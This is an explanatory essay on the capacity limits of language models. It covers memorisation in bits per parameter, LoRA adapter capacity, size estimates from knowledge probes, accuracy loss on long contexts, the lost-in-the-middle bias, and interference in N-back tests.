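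Training lowers the average loss over all passages. If there is room for everything, storing each passage separately works well. If there isn't, a pattern that helps with a thousand passages, such as the fact that "yesterday" usually goes with a past tense, lowers the average more than the details of any single passage would. An overloaded time-sharing computer becomes slow for everybody, whereas a language model with too much training text gets worse at recalling that text and better at handling new text. (Morris and colleagues at first called this change "grokking", a name for delayed generalisation, but the word is gone from the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*)

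The decline in memorisation is an average, and a model can still store a passage that appears many times in its training data. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) cites work showing that commercial language models can recite much of the first *Harry Potter* book. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by planting random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in a model's fine-tuning data and training on that data three times. The model stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 of one that appeared 4 times, and 23.8 of one that appeared 16 times.

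### Why other measurements differ

The figure of 3.6 depends partly on how long the model is trained. When Tan and colleagues trained all 2.2 million parameters of a model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then each doubling of the training time still increased the total, but only by a few per cent.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a lower figure, 2 bits per parameter, for facts. They generated short biographies of invented people, giving each person's date and city of birth, university, subject and employer. These details were random, so their information content can be calculated from the number of possible values, and it comes to about 47.6 bits per person. With 10 million people, each name adds about 4 bits. The full set then contains about 516 million bits, and a model needs about 260 million parameters to store it.

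The models reached 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wording. With 100 repetitions, they reached only 1 bit per parameter. Training for even longer probably wouldn't close the gap with Morris and colleagues' figure. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small models on each fact up to 40,000 times and found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest sets of facts.

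The definitions probably explain more of the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them and recognise the same fact in many wordings. Basareh and colleagues used bare facts without sentences, but counted a set only if the model got every fact in it right. Morris and colleagues gave credit for strings that a model had only partly stored. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time to show how much each contributes.

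Nguyen and colleagues also used random strings but got a much lower result, between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. Some of their strings appeared far more often than others, as words do in ordinary language. During training of their 12-layer models, the most common string would have appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times. The models had little chance to learn the rare strings, which probably explains part of the difference. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers memorised 0.785 bits per parameter when trained on random labels.

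A real model has even less room for arbitrary facts than such experiments suggest. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model's effective memory for such facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, because structured knowledge takes up much of the capacity and standard training techniques discourage pure memorisation.

### The same number of parameters in different places

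Developers often adapt a model by freezing its existing parameters and training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Tan and colleagues measured how much the most common kind, LoRA, stored. On the model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, less than the 3.95 bits the model stored when all its parameters were trained.

An adapter's capacity depended on where its parameters were. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters in the attention part of each layer stored 2.03 bits per parameter. One of almost the same size in the feed-forward part, which consists of ordinary artificial neurons, stored 3.06. An attention adapter can affect a prediction only through the weighted averages that the attention heads take, while a feed-forward adapter directly changes the information at the position where the prediction is made. Larger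 adapters also stored more per parameter than small ones.

A setting elsewhere in the network could also restrict storage. When Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a network trained on Wikipedia text. The random network's outputs were so small that it couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%, however good the adapter was. Raising a token's probability from 1 in 2,048 to 2% saves only about half of its 11 bits. When the researchers added one trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, which showed that it didn't need a trained network to build on.

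These results show that 3.6 bits per parameter is an average over a whole network and that individual parameters have no fixed capacity. The limit counts as emergent because how much each parameter can contribute depends on the others.

In one experiment, the method of counting stored information exaggerated a drop in an adapter's memory that resembled thrashing. By that method, a small adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, stored 54% of the information in 3,200 strings but none of the information in 6,400. Before the adapter is trained, encoding a random string with the model takes 1,068 bits instead of 704, because the model's predictions are suited to ordinary text. The adapter has to remove this excess from a string before any further saving counts as storage, and with 6,400 strings it never did.

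What a model stores in its available capacity depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes among the training questions and compared two ways of training the same adapter. The adapter stored 92% of the information in the codes when fine-tuned on the correct answers, but none when trained by reinforcement learning, because the model could then learn a code only by guessing it and receiving a reward. For the codes that appeared most often, the model produced 1,536 answers per code during reinforcement learning, of which at most 10 were right.

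### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to estimate them by asking models 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them.

Li first tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. The same trend can be used to estimate the size of an unknown model from its score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

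Li presents the bits-per-parameter measurements as the theoretical basis of the method, since a model needs at least enough parameters to hold the facts it knows. On their own, though, these measurements are almost no use for estimating a model's size. Li estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits of information. If every answer needed that much, all 1,400 would take 12,600 bits, which would fit into 3,500 parameters. The size estimates depend instead on the pattern among the 93 models, and on the assumption that companies that keep their model sizes secret train their models in a broadly similar way.

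Differences in training can make the method's estimates badly wrong. It estimated one model with 70 billion parameters at about 490 billion, and another with 109 billion at about 18 billion. Refusals also lower a model's score, and a fall of 5 percentage points halves the estimate. The estimates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters (version 4.6) to 538 billion (4.7) and then 236 billion (4.8). Li attributes this to the later versions refusing to answer more often.

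Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones had memorised no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a given size. Developers have found ways to make small models much better at reasoning without finding ways to make them memorise many more facts.

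### What the number of parameters decides, and what training decides

A model with P parameters of 16 bits each can't store more than 16P bits, however people train it, because its file can have at most 2^(16P) different contents. Doubling the number of parameters doubles this limit. Measured capacities are far below it, but they also grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in experiments by Morris, by Allen-Zhu and Li, and by Nguyen.

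The results of Basareh and colleagues fit this proportion, although they seem to contradict it. They found that the width of a network needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A network with one layer could hold 49,920 facts with just 4,617 parameters outside its table of tokens. But the table had a separate row of numbers for each of the 16,640 people, places or things in the facts, which added about 316,000 parameters. Each fact required the network to pick one of these 16,640 entries, which takes about 14 bits, so all the facts together carried about 700,000 bits, or 2.2 bits per parameter when the table is included.

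How much a language model can memorise depends on its total number of parameters, even in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 "experts", or groups of parameters. These models used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but their capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models with the same total.

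How close a model comes to its storage limit, and what it stores, depend on training. A developer can make a model hold more facts by adding parameters, showing it each fact more often or tuning the training better. Changing the data can have a larger effect than any of these. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might show that a page comes from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold, even though nobody told the models what the marker meant.

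## The context window: a written limit and an unwritten one

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens its developers have set it to accept at once. The system prompt, the user's text and the model's answer all have to fit inside it. For a model whose parameters anyone can download, the window is a number in a configuration file. For Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, the number is 131,072 (128 × 1,024), usually written "128K". One can raise this limit by opening the file and typing a larger number, as Hofstadter jokingly proposed doing for the computer with 35 users.

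Language models also have a limit that isn't written in any file. Most of them make more mistakes as the input grows, and many become unreliable well before the window is full.

### What raising the number achieves

When an input is too long for the window, the software around the model either rejects it or removes part of it. Raising the limit in the configuration file lets the model receive the whole text, but whether it can use the extra text depends on how it represents the order of the tokens.

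Attention takes a weighted average, which is the same whatever order its parts are added in, so designers usually supply extra information about each token's position. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a table with one row of learned numbers for each of 1,024 positions, and no row for position 1,025. Anyone who doubles the context-length setting must also add 1,024 rows and train the model to use them.

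Most current models use rotary position encoding instead, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Before an attention head compares two tokens, it groups the numbers representing each token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The resulting score depends on the difference between the angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. The slowest pairs rotate by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so the angles for two tokens 8,000 places apart differ by 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees, wherever the tokens are in the text.

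This formula gives an answer for any distance, so a larger setting produces no error message. But if the model's training texts were never longer than 8,000 tokens, training never adjusted the parameters for angles above 46 degrees in the slowest pairs. A token 30,000 places back differs by 172 degrees in those pairs. Developers therefore usually change the angles, using methods such as YaRN and LongRoPE, and train the model further on long texts.

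A longer input also takes more computation and memory. The model scores each position against itself and every earlier position, so n tokens require n(n + 1)/2 scores in every attention head. That is 512 million scores for 32,000 tokens and 8.2 billion for 128,000, or 16 times as many for four times the text. While it writes, the model also keeps some numbers in memory for every earlier token. In the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, these take up about 131,000 bytes per token at the usual precision. A full window needs about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the parameters. Raising the context window can therefore exhaust the memory or lead to poor answers, much as raising the number of permitted users on a time-sharing computer could make it thrash.

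### Accuracy falls before the window is full

To find the unwritten limit, researchers have to test models on inputs that fit in the window. Roig (2026), of Kamiwaza AI, did this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* He filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so he knew the right answer to every question and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions required a fact from one document, and some required facts from several. Others were about things the documents didn't mention, to test whether the model would make up an answer.

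Roig tested 26 models with downloadable parameters at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, lengths that all of them officially support. The median loss in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. The largest was 28.3 points, for Llama 3.3 70B, and only one very weak model did better on the longer input. Eleven models could also take 200,000 tokens, and they lost an average of 23.9 points between the shortest and longest inputs. Four of them show how much the pattern varies (figures are percentages of correct answers):

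| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 |

Of the models that declined between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 declined the least, but it dropped sharply after that. GLM 4.6 made up answers to 7% of the questions about missing things at 32,000 tokens and to 72% at 200,000. Roig suggests that mixture-of-experts models may cope better with long inputs, because Qwen3 Next is one, but GLM 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick are also mixture-of-experts models.

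Part of the decline occurred because some questions became harder as the input grew. They involved counting or adding up facts from all the documents, and longer inputs contained more of them. On such questions, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 61% as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. On questions whose answer was in a single document, it fell only from 93% to 82%.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including some of the leading commercial ones, at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The 6,438 test items covered abilities such as finding particular items in a long text, following links in a network, and understanding large software projects. Each summary score averages a model's results over all lengths up to a chosen maximum. When the maximum rose from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, the average model's overall score fell by 24%. Claude Opus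 4.6 had the smallest drop, from 77.1 to 70.5, and GLM 4.7 had the largest, from 39.9 to 15.8.

Some models' scores also dropped suddenly. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM 4.7 from 30.1 to 7.0. The written limit probably explains much of these drops, though they look like the effect of an unwritten one. Both models have windows of about 200,000 tokens, and the test software cut the middle out of any input that was too long for the model. Huang and colleagues warn that results beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both real weakness and this overflow.

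Cutting the middle out of long inputs may also explain an odd result for another model, GLM-5. When the longer inputs were included, its score for answering questions from documents fell by 81%, but its score for learning a task from labelled examples didn't fall. The cut can remove the answer from a collection of documents, while a very large set of examples still has plenty left to learn from.

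Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score for finding items in a text was 85.0 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 for lengths up to 1 million. The second average includes the shorter texts, so the average between 128,000 and 1 million tokens must have been about 45. The model accepts about a million tokens, so cutting off text that exceeds its limit explains little of this decline.

Newer models handle long inputs better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same for lengths up to 128,000 tokens (73.7, 73.4 and 74.6). For lengths up to 1 million, their scores rose from 58.2 to 63.2 to 67.8, probably partly because the later versions have larger windows. All the models in ATLAS date from May 2026 or earlier, and later ones may well have improved.

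### When the model can find everything it needs

The decline can occur even when a model is able to find the relevant passage in a long text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into the evidence and the question, and put irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

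The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then blocked attention to the filler. The model could use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the position encoding still placed them up to 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on a task of adding three numbers from a list, and from 86% to 67% on maths word problems.

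In another version, Du and colleagues put the blank spaces at the start of the input and the evidence right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for a Mistral model. Since the evidence was close to the question, the extra tokens themselves must have caused this drop, whereas only the greater distance could have caused the one seen when the filler was blocked. Length therefore seems to reduce accuracy in at least two ways.

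The exact-recitation test covered only these two fairly small models. Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o still got every sum right but lost 7 points on maths word problems, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

One remedy is to have the model copy the relevant passages and then answer in a fresh session with only those passages and the question. This raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler. It doesn't change the window or the parameters, but it works only if the model copies the right passages.

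### Lost in the middle

A model's accuracy can depend on where a passage is in the input as well as on the input's length. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, as Chowdhury (2026) recounts in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. GPT-3.5 and Claude did well when the document was near the beginning or the end, and much worse when it was in the middle. The effect became known as "lost in the middle".

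Many researchers blamed position encodings, which tend to favour nearby tokens, or patterns the model learns in training. Chowdhury argues that a U-shape exists before training starts, when all the parameters are still random, and that it follows from two parts of the design.

One is causal masking, the rule that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In an untrained network, no token matches any other particularly well, so each attention head weights all the positions the mask allows nearly equally. Rotary encoding doesn't change this, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random.

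Take a text of four tokens, A, B, C and D. In the first layer, each position takes a plain average:

- position 1 contains only A
- position 2 contains A and B, half each
- position 3 contains A, B and C, a third each
- position 4 contains all four, a quarter each

In the second layer, position 4 averages these four results. A is in all of them, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 25/48. D is only in the last, so its share is (1/4)/4, or 3/48. Position 4 predicts the next token, and more than half of what reaches it comes from A.

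The other part of the design is the residual connection, which adds the numbers already at a position to the result of the attention step. This carries each position's own signal forward. Suppose that each layer keeps half of what was at a position and takes the other half from the average. After two layers, position 4 contains these shares:

| Token | Masking only | Masking and residual connections |
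|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 26% |
| B | 27% | 19% |
| C | 15% | 16% |
| D | 6% | 39% |

The residual connections have turned a steady decline into a U-shape, with its lowest point at C. This bias against the middle of the text is emergent, because nobody wrote a rule for it and there has been no training that could have produced it.

More layers strengthen the pull towards the beginning. For a long text and masking alone, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through, after H layers:

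influence = (ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 at every position. With five layers, it is 18.7 for a token 1% of the way in and about 0.0096 for one halfway in, nearly 2,000 times less. Residual connections reduce this difference in a real network, because a signal can skip some of the averaging.

Chowdhury checked the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with 24 layers, by measuring how strongly a small change at each position affected the output at the last position. With random parameters and 2,048 tokens, influence followed a U-shaped curve that closely matched the formula, whether or not the network used rotary encoding. The strongest positions had about 100 times the influence of the weakest. In the fully trained model, the ratio was about 1,000.

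### What training can change

Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the bias, but he measured influence, not whether answers were correct. A trained model can still use a passage in the middle even if the middle has little influence on average, because attention scores depend on content. A head can give most of its weight to one distant token that matches its query. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85 for finding items spread through texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which would be hard to explain if models couldn't use the middle.

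Wu and colleagues measured accuracy in small attention networks that had to find the matching item among eight and report its label. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training examples, the trained networks favoured the beginning, and deeper networks did so more strongly. None showed a U-shape, which appeared in a two-layer network only when the training examples favoured the first and last positions and the network had a position encoding. With causal masking but no position encoding, the network learned to favour the first position but not the last.

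These results suggest that the training data help produce the effect. Ordinary text probably supplies some of the necessary bias, since recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. But a two-layer network with eight items is very different from a language model. Wu and colleagues' theory also leaves out residual connections, and it predicts that in a very deep network all influence ends up at the first token, which researchers don't observe in real models.

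Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the residual connections and estimate their strength separately for each layer. In their account, masking shifts influence towards the beginning, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch between the predicted influence and measurements in trained language models was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without residual connections. This is good evidence that the same effects are present after training. But Chowdhury points out that the estimated strengths come from trained networks, so the comparison can't show how much of the result is due to the architecture alone.

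In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) address the claim that the effect is unavoidable. They prove with simple counterexamples that neither masking nor residual connections alone guarantees a U-shape. If the parameters that carry information through the attention heads were zero after training, the mask would remain but would give early tokens no advantage. A network with residual connections that passes every token through unchanged shows no preference for the end if errors are counted equally at every position.

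The two effects can cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, the residual connections contribute 1, ½ and 1 at the beginning, middle and end, and attention contributes −1, ½ and −1. Influence depends on the square of the contribution, so each set alone gives a U-shape. But their sums are 0, 1 and 0, so together they leave only the middle with any influence.

This doesn't contradict Chowdhury's result for untrained networks. Chowdhury assumes random parameters, while Huan and Yuan allow any values. He also measures only the effect on the last position, and by that measure the network that passes everything through unchanged favours the end as strongly as possible. Huan and Yuan's counterexamples rule out only the stronger claim that every transformer must neglect the middle, however it is trained.

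The architecture therefore creates a bias before training begins, and training can strengthen it, as in Qwen2, or counteract it. The same probably applies to long inputs in general. Nearly all the models in ATLAS share causal masking and residual connections, yet their losses range from 8.5% to 60.5%. The shared features can't explain that range, so it must come from training, window size or finer details of the design.

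Developers can also reduce the bias without retraining. Chowdhury cites 2024 work in which Hsieh and colleagues estimated how much of a model's attention depended only on position and subtracted it, which significantly improved the model's use of the middle. Huan and Yuan instead propose adding a penalty during training when some positions have much more influence than others. In their simulations, each method they tried improved the quantity it targeted, but some didn't reliably reduce the neglect of the middle.

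## Why language models lose track in a letter-matching test

Language models also make mistakes on inputs far too short to strain a context window. Psychologists use the N-back test to measure working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available while a person works with it. The test presents a series of letters one at a time, and for each letter the person or model has to say whether it matches the letter N places earlier. For the letters F, K, D, K, R, T, K, the right answers in a 2-back test are:

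| Letter | Letter two places earlier | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| F | none | no match |
| K | none | no match |
| D | F | no match |
| K | K | match |
| R | D | no match |
| T | K | no match |
| K | R | no match |

The last K is a lure because it repeats a K from three places back instead of two. People often answer "match" to lures, and they do worse as N grows, usually with a marked drop at N = 3.

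Like people, language models get worse as N grows and answer "match" to lures. People have to remember each letter after it disappears, but for a language model every letter stays in the input. Its attention heads can draw on any of them at every step, so the model has no memory store that could overflow. Raising N doesn't make the input longer, since a test usually has 24 letters whatever N is. Poor use of the middle of long inputs can't be the cause either, because the letter that matters is always within a few places of the end.

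### Thin attention or a misunderstood task

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used 50 sequences at each of N = 1, 2 and 3, and eight of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches. A model that always answered "no match" would be right two thirds of the time, so they relied mainly on a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

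d′ = z(share of matches called "match") − z(share of non-matches called "match")

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that answers "match" to 84% of matches and 16% of non-matches has a d′ of about 2. One that answers "match" equally often to both has a d′ of 0.

GPT-3.5's d′ fell to about 1 at N = 3. The researchers had chosen 1 as the threshold for a capacity limit, so they concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about 3, much like a person's. Neither telling the model whether its last answer was right nor asking it to think step by step removed the decline. The researchers suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture. GPT-4 did far better, but testing it was expensive and they stopped at N = 3.

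Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that models lose track because the letters compete for an attention head's weights, which add up to one. Suppose the right letter's score is 3 points higher than that of each of the 23 others. A letter's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so the right letter gets 1/(1 + 23e⁻³), or 47%, and the others share the rest. If the head had more trouble telling the right letter from its neighbours as N grew, more of the weight would go to wrong letters.

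To test this, Gong and Zhang trained very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, only on the N-back test. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter N places back. At higher N it stayed more spread out, and accuracy was lower. But most of their slightly larger networks, with two layers or several heads, scored over 95% at every N they tried. Gong and Zhang warned against comparing such simple networks directly with full-sized language models.

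The models in the original test may also have been doing the wrong task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the earlier letter before saying whether it matched, which showed which letter they had picked. These are the percentages of letters that four of the models named correctly:

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
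| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

Given instructions for 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B did 1-back instead, naming the letter one place back nearly every time. Gemma 2 27B started correctly and drifted into 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis filled its earlier answers with 1-back mistakes, it became more likely to continue with 1-back, so its own errors had probably contributed to the drift.

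Llama 3.1 70B identified the task correctly and kept doing it. At 10-back it still named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% after seeing worked examples of every version from 1-back up. Yet none of its attention heads gave the right letter more than 8.5% of its attention on average. Qwen 2 72B did worse at both 2-back and 3-back, although one of its heads gave the right letter 72% of its attention. A model can therefore do well without a single head that concentrates its attention on the right letter.

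The models' apparent capacity also depended on how they had to answer. When Hu and Lewis told them to list the last N letters before each answer, even the weakest model improved greatly. People wouldn't have time to do this between letters. Misunderstanding the task can't explain the whole decline, since Llama 3.1 70B also got gradually worse as N grew.

### Finding the letter and misreading it

A third explanation is that the model finds the right letter but the other letters interfere with its answer. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that models represent several remembered items in an overlapping form, so a correct answer depends on suppressing the irrelevant ones. Suppressing some of the information about the items' content inside the model improved performance.

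The evidence for interference was still compatible with thin attention. Both explanations predict mistakes on lures, and a head's average attention doesn't show where it attended when the model made a mistake. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tried to distinguish between them. Dongyu Gong was also an author of the ChatGPT study and of the paper that attributed the mistakes to thin attention, and the new results went against that explanation.

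Gong tested 15 models from three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5), with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with an instruction and three solved sequences. It also included the correct answers to all earlier letters in the test, so a model's own errors couldn't mislead it, as Gemma's had. Gong checked which version of the task best fitted each model's answers. It was the version in the instructions in 76 of 90 cases, and the other 14 all came from small models at N = 4 or higher.

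The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, d′ fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the right distance, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Gong then looked for the attention heads that most affected the answer. Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the letter N places back, so that the right answer was "match" for one and "no match" for the other, then copied one head's output from the first run into the second to measure its effect on the answer. Usually one head had much more effect than the rest. At N = 2, copying that head's output alone restored between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

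Thin attention seems to explain few of the misses, because the important heads were usually attending to the right letter when the model missed a real match. Gong counted the five most important heads as finding the right letter if it got at least as much of their attention as either neighbour. By this test, they attended to the wrong letters in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4 (medians across models). In many of the other misses, the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer, and in the rest it favoured the right answer but later layers lost it.

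Qwen2.5-14B didn't fit this pattern. Its top five heads attended elsewhere in 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may show less of what the model is doing. This part of the evidence is therefore weakest for the largest model, which is the most like the models people use.

When a model wrongly answered "match" to a lure, the heads attended more to a neighbouring letter than to the correct one in 91–96% of cases. The heads seem to attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on a lure trial the copy is in the wrong position. To answer correctly, the model also needs to take into account how far back the copy is.

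Gong tested whether the model had this information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a network, to tell real matches from lures. When one match and one lure were picked at random, the median model's own preference ranked them correctly 63% of the time at N = 2, where guessing would give 50%. The best probe was right almost 100% of the time. The probe also recognised most of the lures that a model had wrongly called matches, with a median of 95% at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3.

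The models had therefore computed the matching letter's position, but made little use of it in their answers. A probe can't show why, because a network may contain information that has no effect on its behaviour.

### Changing the model to test the explanation

The two explanations suggest different repairs. If attention is spread too thin, concentrating it should help. If the other letters interfere, weakening them should help more. Gong tested both repairs on all 15 models at N = 2, 3 and 4, leaving 43 cases after excluding two in which the unmodified model was close to guessing.

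Gong sharpened attention in the three most important heads by dividing their scores by 0.67 before the model turned them into weights. In the earlier example, this would increase the right letter's lead from 3 points to about 4.5 and its weight from 47% to 79%. Sharpening raised d′ by a median of only 0.05.

To weaken the other letters, Gong first had to find out how a model represents them. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Gong averaged these lists over many appearances of each of the 20 letters in the test. The differences between the 20 averages show which part of the list records the letter's identity. For each answer, Gong removed half of this part from every earlier letter except the one N places back, in every layer. The model could still register where the other letters were but had less information about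 which letters they were. This raised d′ in 42 of the 43 cases, by a median of 0.60.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Weaken the identity of the other letters | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the same size instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the identity of the right letter (N = 2 and 3 only) | −1.54 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
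| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect, so the gain depended specifically on the letters' identity. Weakening the other letters mainly reduced false alarms. Across the models at N = 2 and 3, the median share of non-matches called "match" fell from 23% to 9%, while the share of real matches recognised hardly changed. With the other letters weakened, Qwen2.5-14B reached a d′ of 3.38 at 3-back, higher than its 2.42 at 2-back without weakening.

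Gong explains the difference between the two repairs with a simple formula. In slightly simplified notation:

d′ = (S + b) / √(D² + R²)

In the formula d′ = (S + b)/√(D² + R²), S is how far the right letter separates matches from non-matches. The other letters add a bias b, which is negative when lures push the model towards "match", and random variation D. R is variation from everything else. With S = 2, b = −0.4 and D = R = 0.8, values invented to give results close to Gong's medians, d′ is 1.41. Halving the influence of the other letters changes b to −0.2 and D to 0.4, which raises d′ to 2.01. But many heads in many layers pass on information about the other letters, and if sharpening three of them removes only 5% of that influence, d′ rises to just 1.47. The formula doesn't explain why removing half of the letters' identity worked better than removing all of it, which raised d′ by a median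 of 0.46.

Thinly spread attention mattered little in full-sized models, but only changing the attention showed this. It had been a reasonable explanation, because letters do compete for an attention head's weight, and in the small networks attention was more spread out when accuracy was lower. The insurance company made a similar mistake when it got a new computer with a faster disk, since the processor was the bottleneck.

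The experiment shows less clearly where the interference happens. Gong weakened the other letters from the first layer onwards, so a head that should match an earlier K would also have been less likely to attend to the wrong K. Some of the improvement may have come from finding the right letter more often, not just from reading it with less interference. Sharpening can't rule this out, because a head already attending to the wrong K would only attend to it more strongly. The method also isn't a practical remedy, because someone has to specify the right letter.

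### Why a second layer removes the limit

Gong also returned to the small networks that had first suggested thinly spread attention as the explanation. These networks had one attention layer, no residual connections and no further processing, and their d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6.

Such a network has trouble comparing letters because its output is a weighted average. Suppose there are only two letters, B and K, which the network represents as 0 and 1, and it takes half of the current letter and half of the earlier one:

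| Current letter | Earlier letter | Average | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0 | match |
| K | K | 1 | match |
| B | K | 0.5 | no match |
| K | B | 0.5 | no match |

Matches and non-matches both average 0.5, so a final step that only multiplies and adds can't separate them, however precisely the network finds the earlier letter. The attention weights have to depend on whether the letters match, so that the network can use the difference in weights to answer.

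In a network with two layers and residual connections, the first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can compare the two. When Gong trained networks of this kind on the test, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6. The network also needs a suitable position encoding. It failed at every N when it had no encoding or one that simply favours nearby letters.

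Thin attention didn't fully explain even the one-layer networks' performance. It predicts that they should get worse at telling neighbouring positions apart as N grows, but this ability didn't decline steadily and was almost unrelated to d′. Sharpening the networks' attention made them perform worse at every N from 1 to 5.

Some networks do have a memory that can fill up. An LSTM, an older design, carries a fixed number of values from one letter to the next and can't look back at the input. Gong found that an LSTM with 512 values did almost perfectly at every N, while one with 32 fell from a d′ of 8.2 to 1.8. Designers can raise the limit by giving the network more values.

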